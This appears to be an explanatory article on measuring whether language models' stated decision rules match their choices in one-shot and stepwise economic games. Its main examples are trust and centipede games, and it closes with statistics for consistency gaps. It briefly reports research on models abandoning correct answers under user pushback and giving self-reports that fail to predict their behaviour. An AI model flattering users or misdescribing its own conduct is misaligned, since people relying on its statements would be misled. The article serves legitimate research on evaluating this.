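# Consistency between AI models' stated policies and their behaviour in one-shot and step-by-step interactions

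## What is compared when a model's stated policy is checked against its behaviour?

Consistency between stated policy and behaviour is the degree to which a language model's account of how it decides matches the decisions it makes. A stated policy is the decision rule a model gives when asked how it decides, or would decide, in a certain kind of situation. Researchers compare this rule with the choices the same model makes in situations of that kind. Much of the work uses small games from economics, which are situations where each party's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. These games have few moves and exact payoffs, so it is usually clear whether a choice follows a rule. The comparison is complicated because an experimenter can present the same game in two forms. In a one-shot presentation, the model receives a description of the whole interaction and answers once.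 In a stepwise presentation, the interaction unfolds over several turns, and the model makes each choice as it comes up.

### Why behaviour is a rate

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue the text it is given. That text, called the context, includes the user's question, any instructions from the developer, and everything earlier in the conversation. From the context, the model computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A sampling step picks one token and adds it to the context, and the process repeats.

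Because of the sampling, the same question can get different answers. A setting called temperature controls how often sampling departs from the most probable token. Some variation remains even at a temperature of zero, which should in theory remove it. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an engineering post from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this remaining variation to the servers. A server processes many users' requests in batches, the batch size depends on how busy the server is, and the arithmetic comes out slightly differently at different batch sizes.

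A single answer is weak evidence of what a model does, so researchers ask many times and record a rate. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured sycophancy, the tendency to give way to the user, as the share of cases in which a model abandons a correct answer after the user pushes back. They recorded a separate rate for each school or university subject in a standard knowledge test. Rates from small samples often differ by chance. If a model picks an option in 14 of 20 runs on Monday and in 11 of 20 on Tuesday, the model itself may not have changed.

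Context causes a different problem, because a rule that a model has just stated is still in its context when it answers the next question. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, warn that a model often tries to stay consistent with its earlier answers in the same chat, so they call for a fresh session for each prompt. Otherwise, an experiment would measure how well a model follows a rule it has just stated, which is much easier than acting on a rule that nobody has mentioned.

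### Policies and preferences

OpenAI's *Key Concepts in RL*, a teaching text on training by reward, defines a policy as a rule that an agent uses to decide what actions to take. A deterministic policy gives one action for each situation, while a stochastic policy gives each action a probability. In this technical sense, a language model's policy is the pattern its choices follow, whether or not any sentence describes that pattern. Its stated policy is a sentence describing how it chooses. A model that answers "I return what people entrust to me" has described a deterministic policy. If it returns things four times out of five, the statement is right about its usual choice but wrong in a fifth of cases.

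Economists have an older, similar distinction between stated preferences, which are what people say they want, and revealed preferences, which are what their choices show. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), the economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preference by choice alone, without reference to mental states, but most economists did not adopt the radical form of his proposal. The entry also describes two ways to understand an answer to the question "which do you prefer?", either as verbal behaviour, like any other act, or as a report by someone with privileged access to their own mind. A model's stated rule can be mistaken if it is a report, but if it is verbal behaviour, a rule and a choice that conflict are just two acts that differ. Under either reading, one can test whether the rule predicts the model's choices without deciding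 whether the model has preferences in the sense that a person does.

Gu and colleagues applied the distinction to language models, testing GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They defined a model's stated preference as the principle it favours when answering a general question, and its revealed preference as the principle its choices favour in a concrete scenario. A deviation occurs when the two differ. In one of their examples, the general question is whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about jobs, and the concrete test is which pronoun the model uses for a nurse and for an engineer.

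Some pairs in the set match less clearly. Another general question asks whether people put looks above money when they choose a partner, and its scenario casts the model as a man called Peter, choosing between two women. A model could answer the question about people correctly and still choose differently as Peter without breaking any rule of its own. A model states a policy only when it says what it does itself, not when it says what people do or ought to do.

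Researchers also dispute what counts as a revealed preference. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that a scenario such as steering an imaginary car towards one pedestrian or five is hypothetical and gives the model no reason to infer that it faces an actual choice. In their own experiments, 20 models had to carry out the task they picked. By that standard, most games played with language models reveal no preferences, since the model gets no money and the points buy nothing. The objection is fair for preferences, but it has less force against the narrower question of whether a stated rule predicts the model's output when someone describes the situation and asks for a move. A model in charge of a real account would also produce its moves as text that other software carries out.

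### A trust game and three questions

The trust game comes from an experiment that Berg and colleagues published in 1995. The first player starts with $10 and decides how much to send to the second player. The experimenter triples that amount, and the second player decides how much to give back. Economists read the amount sent as a measure of trust and the amount returned as a measure of reciprocity.

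A smaller version is enough for most purposes. The first player either stops, which gives payoffs of (1,1), or sends. If the first player sends, the second player either returns, which gives (2,2), or keeps, which gives (0,3). The first number in each pair is the first player's payoff.

A second player who cares only about its own payoff keeps, because 3 is more than 2. A first player who foresees this stops, because 1 is more than 0. They end at (1,1), although both would prefer (2,2). The same reasoning applies to the full game. *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* (2025) notes that the first player sends nothing in the only equilibrium where each player makes its best choice at every point. People often do otherwise. In one experiment surveyed in *The strategy versus the direct-response method* (Brandts and Charness, 2011), first players with 50 units sent about 30.

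The second player is better for testing a stated policy because, once the first player has sent, the second has nothing left to forecast. The first player's choice depends on a forecast as well as on a rule, and either can change without the other. *Social Priors* (2026) asked models in one call how much they would send, and in another how much they expected back if they sent the full $10. A version of the model OLMo with prosocial training sent an unfamiliar person $3.4, and a version with antisocial training sent $1.1, yet the expected returns were $12.6 and $13.2 respectively. If a first player's choice departs from its rule, a changed forecast might be the reason.

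An experimenter can question a model in the second seat in three ways.

| Question | What the model reads | What the answers give |
|---|---|---|
| Rule question | "When someone has trusted you and you could gain by keeping what they sent, how do you decide?" | Stated policy |
| Advance question | The rules of the game, then "If the first player sends, will you return or keep?" | One-shot choice |
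| Live question | The rules of the game, then "The first player has sent. Do you return or keep?" | Stepwise behaviour |

The second player has only one move, so the live question is the shortest possible step-by-step presentation. In longer games, the experimenter asks the live question at every point that play reaches.

Experimental economists call the advance question the strategy method and the live question the direct-response method. With human players, the live question has a drawback that *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes as incompleteness, meaning that the experimenter learns nothing about points that play never reaches. Brandts and Charness give an example with the same structure as the small trust game. Only five of 66 first players passed the decision on, so direct response would have produced five observations of the second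 player where the strategy method produced 66. Telling the other 61 second players that their partner had passed would have been deception, which experimental economists forbid. This problem mostly goes away with a language model. The experimenter can make the first player a simple program that always sends, so that the live question is always true.

The rule question is the hard one to score because a model can only return or keep in the game, but its stated rule can be "it depends", which forbids neither. The result depends on where an experiment allows such answers. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that when models could give a neutral answer to the abstract question, their stated values matched their forced choices much better, because weak preferences dropped out of the comparison. When models could also stay neutral in the concrete scenarios, many did so consistently, and the match fell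 to about zero or below.

### Three comparisons

Comparing a model's answers to the rule question and the advance question tests whether its stated policy covers the particular case. The model answers both before anything has happened, as if from outside the game. A mismatch would show that the rule fails to describe the model's choices even under easy conditions, or that it was too vague to apply. An experimenter can reduce the vagueness by asking about a narrow class of situations. For example, "I return what people send me in trust" rules out keeping the money, while "I try to be cooperative" could allow it.

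Comparing a model's answers to the rule question and the live question comes closest to what people want to know about a model in use, since a working agent makes each choice as it comes up. A mismatch shows that the model's stated policy fails to predict its behaviour where someone would rely on it. It doesn't show why, because two things change at once: the model moves from a general rule to a particular case, and from a hypothetical case to an actual one.

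The remaining comparison is between the advance question and the live question. Neither asks the model to describe itself. Both ask for a choice, with identical payoffs and wording that differs by little more than an "if". Standard game theory predicts no difference, because it treats a game written as a table of complete plans as equivalent, for this purpose, to the same game written as a tree of moves. A mismatch would mean that presentation alone changes the choice.

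Human players sometimes show the same mismatch. Brandts and Charness found 29 studies that compared answering live with answering in advance. Sixteen reported no difference, four reported a difference and nine had mixed results. One of the four used a simplified trust game in which the first player passed everything or nothing, and second players gave back 12.6 units on average when they answered live and 7.4 when they answered in advance. In *Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2025), people cooperated about equally often under both methods. A similar gap in a model therefore does not prove a defect peculiar to machines, but it is still a problem for a developer who tests the model with one-shot questions and then deploys it in multi-turn conversations.

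Locating an inconsistency takes all three measurements. Suppose a model's stated rule implies returning in 95 runs out of 100, but the model returns in only 40 when it answers live. If the advance question also gives 95, the stated rule matches the model's advance choices but not its live ones, and the difference probably comes from how the choice is presented. If the advance question gives 40, the model's advance and live choices agree, and the stated rule describes them wrongly.

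If a model's stated policy matched its behaviour, developers could learn how it would act by asking it, which takes less work than building a test. Blandfort and Pawar point out that behavioural tests cover a small fraction of the settings a deployed model may encounter, and that the missing ones, such as long tasks with tools and several parties, are the most expensive to build. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar use for researchers who simulate human subjects with models. If a model's predictions about its characters matched how it then played them, a few prompts could expose a bad simulation before anyone paid to run it. In the trust game, the predictions of Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) and Gemma 2 27B were systematically inconsistent with their play.

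Early evidence outside games also shows a poor match between models' self-reports and their behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar asked Llama-3.3-70B how often it would abandon a correct answer under pushback, and it answered 0% for every subject, while its measured rate varied by subject. Over nine evaluations and twelve model configurations, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the correlation between such direct self-reports and measured behaviour was +0.04. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), models' ratings of their own guardedness correlated at −0.14 with human observers' ratings, although the observers agreed better about guardedness than about any other trait. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found several traits on which higher self-ratings went with lower scores in concrete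 scenarios. These results concern habits and personality traits, and a rule for a two-move game is much simpler to state and follow, so they don't settle how models behave in strategic situations.

In the trust game, a first player who believes a wrong account of the second player's policy can end up with a lower payoff. The first player needs to know the probability p that the second player returns. Sending gives the first player 2p on average and stopping gives 1, so a first player who wants the highest average payoff should send only if p is above one half. If the second player is the model that claims to return 95 times in 100 but returns 40 times in 100, a first player who believes the claim expects an average of 1.9 from sending but gets 0.8, which is less than it would have had by stopping.

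## When are a one-shot choice and a sequence of steps the same interaction?

A player's advance answer and live answer can contradict each other only if both belong to the same game. Game theorists treat two trees of moves as strategically the same game if both reduce to the same table of complete plans. People's choices in experiments mostly fit this view. An advance question can also change the game without anyone noticing, usually because the answer binds the player or because somebody else reads it. The player then has a good reason to answer differently.

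### The tree and the table

The tree is the game's extensive form. Each branching point belongs to one player, the branches are the actions open to that player, and each end of the tree has a payoff for everyone. A player can't always tell which point play has reached, for instance when an opponent holds hidden cards. The points a player can't tell apart form one information set, and the player must choose the same action at all of them. A pure strategy specifies one action for every information set at which the player might have to move, including those that play may never reach.

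The table is the game's normal form. It has a row for each of the first player's plans and a column for each of the second player's, and each cell gives the payoffs for that pair of plans. In the small trust game, each player makes one decision between two options, so each has two plans.

| | Return if the first player sends | Keep if the first player sends |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Send | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |

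The entries in the top row are identical because the second player's plan has no effect when the first player stops. For the same reason, keeping only weakly dominates returning. One plan weakly dominates another if it does at least as well against every choice the other player could make and better against at least one. Keeping and returning both give the second player 1 if the first player stops, but keeping gives 3 and returning gives 2 if the first player sends.

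A Nash equilibrium is a pair of plans such that neither player gains by changing only their own. Of the four cells, only stop-and-keep is an equilibrium. From send-and-return the second player would switch to keeping, from send-and-keep the first player would switch to stopping, and from stop-and-return the first player would switch to sending. Players can also choose between plans at random, which adds some equilibria. If the second player plans to return with a probability of one half or less, stopping is still a best choice for the first player, and the second player loses nothing by planning this because they never get to move. These equilibria also end at (1,1).

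### Drawing a plan or drawing each move

Longer games have many more plans. In the centipede game, two players take turns, and on each turn a player either takes the larger share of a growing pot, which ends the game, or passes. Hu and colleagues ran an experiment with several versions. In one, in simplified units, a first player who takes at once gets 1 and leaves the second player 0. Each pass adds 0.8 to both shares but gives the larger one to the other player, so a second player who takes on the next move gets 1.8 and leaves 0.8. There are six moves, and if nobody takes, the first player gets 5.8 and the second 4.8. The second player, who moves last, does slightly better by taking on that move (5 instead of 4.8). The first player can foresee that and does better by taking one move earlier (4.2 instead of 4). The same reasoning runs back to the opening move, so in equilibrium the first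 player takes immediately.

Each player has three decisions in this game and so eight plans. In four of them, the player takes at the first opportunity, so these plans differ only in later choices that the player never reaches. Merging plans that always lead to the same result leaves four: take at the first, second or third opportunity, or never take. The table of merged plans is called the reduced normal form. Pahl and Pimienta (2025), in *Robust Equilibria in Generic Extensive-Form Games*, also delete any plan that gives the same payoffs as a random mixture of other plans, and they call two games equivalent if this leaves the same table for both.

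A player who chooses at random can draw a whole plan at the start and follow it, which game theorists call a mixed strategy, or draw an action separately at each decision point, which they call a behavioural strategy. A language model that gives a complete plan when asked in advance does roughly the first, and a model that plays through a conversation does the second.

Kuhn's theorem connects one-shot and step-by-step choice for players with perfect recall. Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation*, describe these as players who never forget information they received or actions they took. For such a player, every mixed strategy has a behavioural strategy that produces each ending with the same probability, whatever the other players do, and the reverse also holds. At each point, the matching behavioural strategy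 chooses an action with a probability equal to that action's share among the plans that would bring the player there. If a centipede player draws one of the four reduced plans with equal probability, the same player choosing step by step would take with probability 1/4 at the first opportunity, 1/3 at the second, where three plans remain, and 1/2 at the third.

Without perfect recall, a one-shot choice and a sequence of steps are no longer equivalent. For example, a player might have to say "left" or "right" twice and want to say the same word both times, with each word equally likely so that an opponent can't guess it. The player can do this by choosing the word at random in advance and using it both times. A player who has forgotten the first word when the second is due has to draw again independently, and two independent draws can't guarantee a match while keeping both words equally likely.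 A language model normally has the earlier turns in its context, so it has something close to perfect recall. It loses that when software cuts old turns from a long conversation or hands each step to a fresh session. Carminati and colleagues show that a forgetful player is mathematically equivalent to a team whose members can't communicate during play, which fairly describes several sessions of one model working on parts of one task.

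Kuhn's theorem shows that a player with perfect recall can produce the same results whether the interaction is presented as a one-shot choice or as a sequence of steps, but it doesn't guarantee that a person or a model will.

### The claim that equivalent games should get equivalent play

In 1952 the mathematician F. B. Thompson defined two games as strategically equivalent if they have the same reduced normal form. Equivalent games have the same Nash equilibrium outcomes. In 1986 Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens argued that any good theory of how games should be played must also give equivalent games the same solutions, a property called invariance. The intuition is that a plan already covers every point the player might reach. On reaching one, the player learns only that the game has got there, which the plan for that point already assumed. So a player who thought carefully when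 making the plan has no new reason to choose differently.

One objection to invariance comes from subgame perfection, a stricter test than Nash equilibrium. It requires the players' plans to be in equilibrium in every subgame, meaning from any point in the tree where the rest could stand as a game of its own, even if play never reaches that point. The table of the trust game allows equilibria in which the second player plans to return the money up to half the time. Subgame perfection rules them out, because a second player who has received the money does better by keeping it. A defender of invariance can reply that the table already contained this information, since deleting weakly dominated plans removes the same equilibria.

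That reply works for the trust game, but Kohlberg and Mertens themselves observed, as Hu and colleagues recount, that many popular refinements of Nash equilibrium give different answers for equivalent games. They did not reject invariance. According to Pahl and Pimienta, they looked for a concept that would fit both the tree and the table, and arrived at hyperstability. A hyperstable equilibrium must survive small payoff changes in the original game and in every equivalent game.

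Pahl and Pimienta illustrate this with a game in which the first player can stay out, which gives both players 2, or go in, after which both choose simultaneously between two options. Going in gives payoffs of (3,1) if both choose the first player's favourite, (1,3) if both choose the second player's favourite, and nothing if their choices differ. Staying out is in equilibrium as long as the second player would choose their own favourite at least a third of the time. But this depends entirely on what the second player would do at a point that play never reaches, and Pahl and Pimienta build an equivalent game in which a tiny change in payoffs eliminates this equilibrium. A model's stated policy for a situation it has never been in is also an untested plan, and theorists have argued for decades about how much weight such plans deserve.

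### Binding answers and announcements

Answering in advance often changes the game in other ways, although both sides of that dispute assume it doesn't. Suppose the second player writes down an answer that a computer will carry out, and the first player reads it before deciding. The second player then in effect moves first. If the answer is "return", the first player sends and both get 2. If it is "keep", the first player stops and both get 1. A second player who cares only about payoffs should therefore answer "return", even though the same player should keep in the original game.

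In the strategy method, the answer binds the second player, but the first player doesn't see it. The answer can't influence anyone, so the argument for equivalence applies and a selfish player should answer "keep". Language models often aren't told who will see their answers, and for a player in that position the best answer depends on a guess. Let *v* be the probability that the first player sees the answer and acts on it, and *s* the probability that the first player sends the money anyway if they don't. Answering "return" gains 1 in the first case and loses *s* on average in the second, because the player gets 2 instead of 3 whenever the money is sent. A binding "return" is therefore the better answer if *v* is greater than (1 − *v*) × *s*. If *s* is one half, this means *v* must be above one third.

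An announcement is an answer that others can read but that doesn't bind the player. Announcing "return" benefits the second player if the first player believes it, since the first player then sends. But once the money arrives, the second player gets more by keeping it. A selfish second player would therefore announce "return" and keep, and a first player who expects this would ignore the announcement and stop. Parfit's hitchhiker, a puzzle in which a driver will rescue a stranded traveller only if the driver expects to be paid afterwards, has the same structure. A model that states its policy in a chat is making an announcement to an audience it may know nothing about.

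Players may also care about more than the money. In *Invariance of Equilibrium to the Strategy Method II*, Chen and Schonger point out that answering in advance and answering live are equivalent in the monetary game, but people play a game whose payoffs are whatever they value. A choice at one decision point can affect how a player feels about another. For example, someone who takes pride in having a generous plan enjoys that pride even if the first player stops and the plan never costs anything. Chen and Schonger find that ignoring such links can bias an experiment's results substantially.

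Beliefs can matter as well. *Strategy vs. Direct Response Method* (Chen and Roel, 2019) considers a second player who wants to be nice to nice people and nasty to nasty people. When this player responds live, their earlier beliefs about the first player are irrelevant because they have seen the first player's move. A player who fills in a plan in advance can only guess which of their answers will count.

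A gap between advance and live answers is an inconsistency if the player has the same information, payoffs and memory in both cases, if nobody can react to the advance answer, and if the player cares only about how the game ends. The model in the earlier example returns in 95 runs out of 100 when asked in advance and in 40 when asked live. If the model was told that the first player would read its advance answer, the gap may be sensible strategy. If it was told that the answer would stay hidden and then be carried out, the gap can't be justified that way. If the prompt left this out, as prompts often do, the gap is hard to interpret, and the experimenter would do better to fix the wording and run the experiment again.

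### One-shot games and repeated games

In a repeated game, the players play the same game several times and remember earlier rounds, so a choice in one round can change what the other player does in the next. Suppose that after every round of the trust game there is a probability *d* of another round, and that the first player sends until the second player keeps once, then never sends again. A second player who always returns gets 2 in every round, for an expected total of 2/(1 − *d*). One who keeps gets 3 now and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 3 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Returning is at least as good when *d* is at least one half. A player who keeps in a single game and returns in a repeated one may be following the same rule, "get as much as I can", in both.

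This depends on the players not knowing when the game will end. If both know which round is last, a selfish second player keeps in that round, the first player foresees this and stops, and the same reasoning applies backwards through each earlier round, as in the centipede game.

A repeated game is easy to confuse with a single game presented in steps, because both take several turns. Spreading the moves of one game over several messages leaves the game unchanged, but asking a model to play ten rounds with the same partner creates a different game. Economists who want participants to play a one-shot game many times have to avoid creating a repeated game. In *Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, for example, participants joined new random groups in every round.

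The proper one-shot counterpart of a repeated game is a plan for the entire sequence, and such a plan is very large. Each round of the small trust game can end in three ways, so over ten rounds there are 29,524 points where the second player might have to decide. Experimenters therefore ask for a short rule. Brandts and Charness, in their survey, describe a repeated prisoner's dilemma (a game where each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect). Participants chose their moves in advance, and these could depend only on whether the round was the last and whether the other player had cooperated. Their choices were almost identical to those of people who learned these facts before choosing (p = 0.992).

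### What people do

Reinhard Selten introduced the strategy method in 1967 to improve on the "protocol method", in which participants chose live and wrote down a reason for each choice, and researchers then sorted the reasons into types. According to Brandts and Charness, the protocol method had several drawbacks. Selten let people play the game live until they understood it and then had them write out a complete strategy, which they could discuss and revise. Most later experiments skip the practice rounds and ask for a choice at each decision point.

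*Hot vs. Cold* (Brandts and Charness, 2000) was the first direct test with very simple games. In the 1998 working-paper version, students in Barcelona played either a prisoner's dilemma or the game of Chicken, with one player moving before the other. In the prisoner's dilemma, if the first player cooperated, the second could cooperate too, for 1,200 pesetas each (about $8), or defect and get 1,600 while the first player got 400. Of the second players who saw the first player cooperate, 37% cooperated in return (10 of 27). Of those who said in advance how they would respond to cooperation, 47% chose to cooperate (16 of 34). In Chicken the difference went the other way, with just over half responding generously after seeing the first player's move and 42% when answering in advance.

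Neither difference was statistically significant, and Brandts and Charness concluded that the method had made no difference. But the samples were small, so the results are weaker evidence of similar behaviour than that conclusion suggests. The prisoner's dilemma figures are compatible with a true gap of about 35 percentage points in favour of advance answers, or of about 15 points in favour of live ones.

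*Position Uncertainty* collected far more choices. Its 85 participants played a prisoner's dilemma in groups of five, moving in turn. They knew what the two players before them had done but often not their own position. They played ten rounds by saying in advance what they would do in each situation, did an unrelated counting task, then played ten rounds live. The researchers compared each live decision with what players had said in advance for the same situation. People cooperated in 43.2% of cases in advance and 45.9% live, which was not a significant difference (McNemar's test, p = 0.2362). Because everyone answered in advance first, the study can't separate the effect of the method from any effect of practice or boredom.

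McNemar's test compares paired yes-or-no answers and counts only the pairs in which the answer changed. If the researchers paired all 850 decisions, a net change of 23 choices with this p-value implies that roughly 350 to 380 choices switched, in nearly equal numbers in each direction. Some of that is ordinary variation from one round to the next. But averages can be nearly identical even when many choices switch, so a study of whether a particular player keeps to a plan has to look at the pairs.

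The largest comparison so far is *Strategy vs. direct-response method* (2026), an online experiment with over 8,000 participants. It used a prisoner's dilemma and a small ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Second players were about equally likely to reward cooperation and to reject unfair offers whether they answered in advance or after seeing the first player's move. Those who answered in advance were less likely to reward defection or to reject a fair offer, which the paper interprets as making fewer mistakes. If that is right, a gap between the two methods can come from careless live choices as well as from insincere plans.

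In the survey by Brandts and Charness, the clearest difference is in punishment. In all five studies that allowed a comparison, people punished or rejected more when they responded live than when they answered in advance. In one of them, responders punished players who sent a message about what they intended to do and then broke their word 56% of the time live and 28% of the time in advance. *Emotions and reasons in a hot versus cold experiment*, by Brosig, Weimann and Yang, used games like the trust game, except that the second player could also pay to punish a first player who didn't trust them. When punishment was cheap, 42% of the second players who had seen the first player choose not to trust them punished it, compared with none of those who answered in advance. When it was expensive, the methods gave similar results.

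The pattern is weaker for rewards, such as returning money in a trust game. Of six studies, one found clearly more generosity in live play, one found slightly more, and four found no difference.

All four of the survey's clear differences came from the 13 comparisons in which people made at most two choices in advance, rather than the 16 with three or more. This is surprising, because two situations are easier to imagine than twenty. Differences were also somewhat more common when people played only once. Both patterns rest on only a few studies, but the small trust game, with one advance choice and a single round, belongs to the group in which the two methods most often gave different results.

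Some experiments in the survey let the same person plan first and then reconsider, which is the closest human parallel to checking a model's stated policy against its behaviour. Most people stuck to their plans. In an insurance experiment, two of 63 people changed their choice once they knew their situation. In a trust game where changing cost a little money, 12 of 80 people changed theirs, six to give more and six to give less.

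Players departed from their submitted strategies more often in a cooperation game between overlapping generations. Without advice, three of 31 choices contradicted the player's own strategy. When the experimenters recommended cooperating until someone defects and then always defecting, eight of 30 did. Typically, the player had adopted the recommended rule but then cooperated when it called for defection. In this small sample, a harsh rule suggested by someone else was easier to agree to than to carry out.

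Presenting a game as a table rather than a tree can by itself also change how people play. In a 1994 study, Andrew Schotter and colleagues showed people the same games in both forms. In a simple two-stage game, one player could make an incredible threat, meaning one that the player would not want to carry out if the time came. People were much more likely to use or fear such threats when they saw the table. The effect shrank or disappeared in two more complicated games.

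The centipede game has produced the most precise evidence, because theory predicts the direction of the gap. In *Hot versus cold behavior in centipede games*, García-Pola, Iriberri and Kovářík (2020) had different groups of people play four centipede games, either step by step or by making a one-shot choice. In three of the four games, the step-by-step players ended the game earlier. An earlier study had the same people play the same game both ways in a row and found no difference, perhaps because they repeated their first choice.

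Hu and colleagues then designed an experiment to find out why this happens. They started from a theory in which some players choose at random and everyone else believes that the other players are less sophisticated than they are. A random player takes at their first opportunity half the time, whether they play live or give a yes-or-no answer in advance for each of their three decision points. If they instead choose from a list of the four reduced plans, they take at their first opportunity only a quarter of the time. More sophisticated players expect this and pass for longer too, since the pot is still growing. The theory therefore predicts that people will end the game later when they choose from the four plans, and that answering at every point in advance will give the same result as live play.

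Hu and colleagues used a pilot with 16 people to estimate how sophisticated players are. From that estimate they picked six games, three that should show a large gap and three that should show a small one. Then 192 participants played all six games under all three methods. They got no feedback between games except what they learned from live play, which always came last.

On average the game ended at stage 4.00 when people chose from the list of plans, 3.86 when they answered at every point in advance and 3.86 when they played live. The list differed significantly from both other methods (p = 0.025 and p = 0.044), which did not differ from each other. The theory predicted the direction of the effect correctly, but the effect was only about a seventh of a stage. The theory was wrong about the sizes, because the games chosen to show large gaps showed no larger ones than the games chosen to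 show small ones. A version that also allowed for noisy choices, which become more accurate as more money is at stake, fitted the data better and accounted for the sizes. Hu and colleagues turned to it after seeing the first version fail, so it still needs a test on new data.

Noisy choice alone can make advance and live answers differ in the small trust game. Suppose the second player is selfish but error-prone, and returns with probability 1/(1 + e^(2*g*)), where *g* is the average cost of returning. In live play, *g* is 1, and the player returns about 12% of the time. In advance, a player who expects the first player to send only one time in ten faces an average cost of 0.1, and says "return" about 45% of the time. The player values money equally in both cases, but a careless answer costs less on average when the situation will probably never come up. An experimenter can remove this source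 of difference by telling the second player in advance that the first player always sends.

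## How is a gap between statement and behaviour measured?

To measure a consistency gap, an experimenter asks a model for its rule, works out what the rule predicts at each decision point, and compares those predictions with the model's sampled choices in the one-shot and step-by-step versions. Because two batches of answers from the same model differ by chance, the experimenter must also estimate how much of the gap is due to random variation.

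### From a rule to predictions

A model's stated rule can vary between sessions, so the experimenter asks for it many times, each time in a fresh session. A scorer who hasn't seen the model's choices then writes down the choices each answer predicts. In the small trust game, "I return what people send me" predicts "return" at the second player's only decision point. "I return it unless the other player has cheated me" predicts the same in a single game, but in a repeated game the prediction depends on the history. "It depends" gives no prediction, so the experimenter should ask the model what its choice depends on.

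If the model still gives no condition for a decision point, the scorer records no prediction there. A model could match all its predictions by stating conditions only for easy cases, so an agreement score means little without the share of decision points that the rules covered.

The scorer is often another language model, which adds noise. In tests described in *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), a judge model changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items, even at a temperature of zero. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) checked for this by repeating 200 judgements five times each. On average, 92.3% of the verdicts on an item matched the most common verdict for that item. Random yes-or-no verdicts would score about 69%, so 92.3% is about three quarters of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

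### Rates and their errors

The simplest metric is the difference in rates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model playing second in the trust game always states the rule "I return what people send me", which implies a return rate of 100%. The model returns in 90% of runs when asked in advance and in 60% when asked live. The gap is then 10 percentage points between the rule and the advance answers, 40 between the rule and the live answers, and 30 between the advance and live answers.

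The standard error is the typical distance between a measured rate and the true one. For a rate *p* measured over *n* independent runs, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For the difference between two separately measured rates, the experimenter squares the two standard errors, adds them and takes the square root.

| | 100 runs per question | 20 runs per question |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the advance rate (90%) | 3.0 points | 6.7 points |
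| Standard error of the live rate (60%) | 4.9 points | 11.0 points |
| Standard error of the 30-point gap | 5.7 points | 12.8 points |
| Approximate 95% range for the gap | 19 to 41 points | 5 to 55 points |

With 20 runs, the experimenter can say that there is probably a gap, but not whether it is very small or very large. The standard error formula also fails when the observed rate is 0% or 100%. A model that returns in all 20 runs gets a standard error of zero, although a model with a true rate of 86% would also return in all 20 runs about one time in 20.

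Games need more runs than question-answering tests to give stable results. In *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) had ten open-weight models play each other in five games. The share of model pairs they could tell apart levelled off only at about 150 runs per game, whereas earlier work had found that about five repeats were enough for question-answering tests.

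A hundred runs of one trust game can't show what a model would do with other payoffs or another cover story. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) splits the total variance into the part that comes from a model answering the same question differently and the part that comes from the choice of questions. Repeating a question reduces only the first part, so a good test spreads its runs over many scenarios. It should also use the same scenarios for every presentation and compare the results scenario by scenario, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends for comparing two models. In one of Wang's examples, the smallest difference that a 164-question test can detect between two models is 11 points if they are analysed separately, but 2 to 4 points if the analysis pairs the questions and averages repeated answers.

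### Agreement, distance and rank

A second metric is agreement per decision point, the share of points at which two choices match. It is useful because averages can be equal even when many individual choices differ. Agreement needs a baseline, because a model whose choices vary doesn't always agree with itself. In the trust game example, an advance answer and a live answer match 58% of the time (0.9 × 0.6 for both returning, plus 0.1 × 0.4 for both keeping), while two live answers match only 52% of the time. Live answers therefore match advance answers more often than they match each other, even though the rates of returning differ by 30 points.

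Total variation distance compares two whole distributions by taking half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities of each option. With two options it equals the difference in rates, so it is 0.3 in the trust game example. For more options, suppose a centipede player takes at the first, second or third opportunity, or never, with probabilities of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% in a one-shot presentation and 30%, 30%, 20% and 20% in live play. The differences add up to 60 percentage points, so the distance is also 0.3. Both samples need the same temperature because, as *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) points out, a change in sampling settings alone increases the distance.

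This distance can't be negative, so chance alone makes the measured value positive even when there is no real difference. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (2026) calls the measured distance between a model and an independent copy of itself the self-noise floor. The paper compared several programs for running the same model. As the number of repetitions grew, the distance between two settings that in fact ran the same code kept shrinking towards the floor, while the distance between two settings that ran different code levelled off above zero.

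In the trust game, two batches of 20 live runs with a true return rate of 60% differ by about 12 percentage points on average by chance, and two batches of 100 by about 5.5 points. To estimate this floor, the experimenter runs the live question a second time, calculates the same metric between the two live batches and subtracts the result from the measured gap. This correction tends to understate a large gap, because chance lowers the measured value about as often as it raises it. *Beyond Leaderboards* uses a simpler rule and reports a difference as an effect only if it exceeds the spread of the repeats.

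The floor, meaning how often repeated runs of the same model disagree, can be high even for recent models. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) had models analyse the same simulated data three times and decide each time whether returns were predictable. Two runs disagreed 12% of the time for Opus, 15% for Sol and 20% for Terra.

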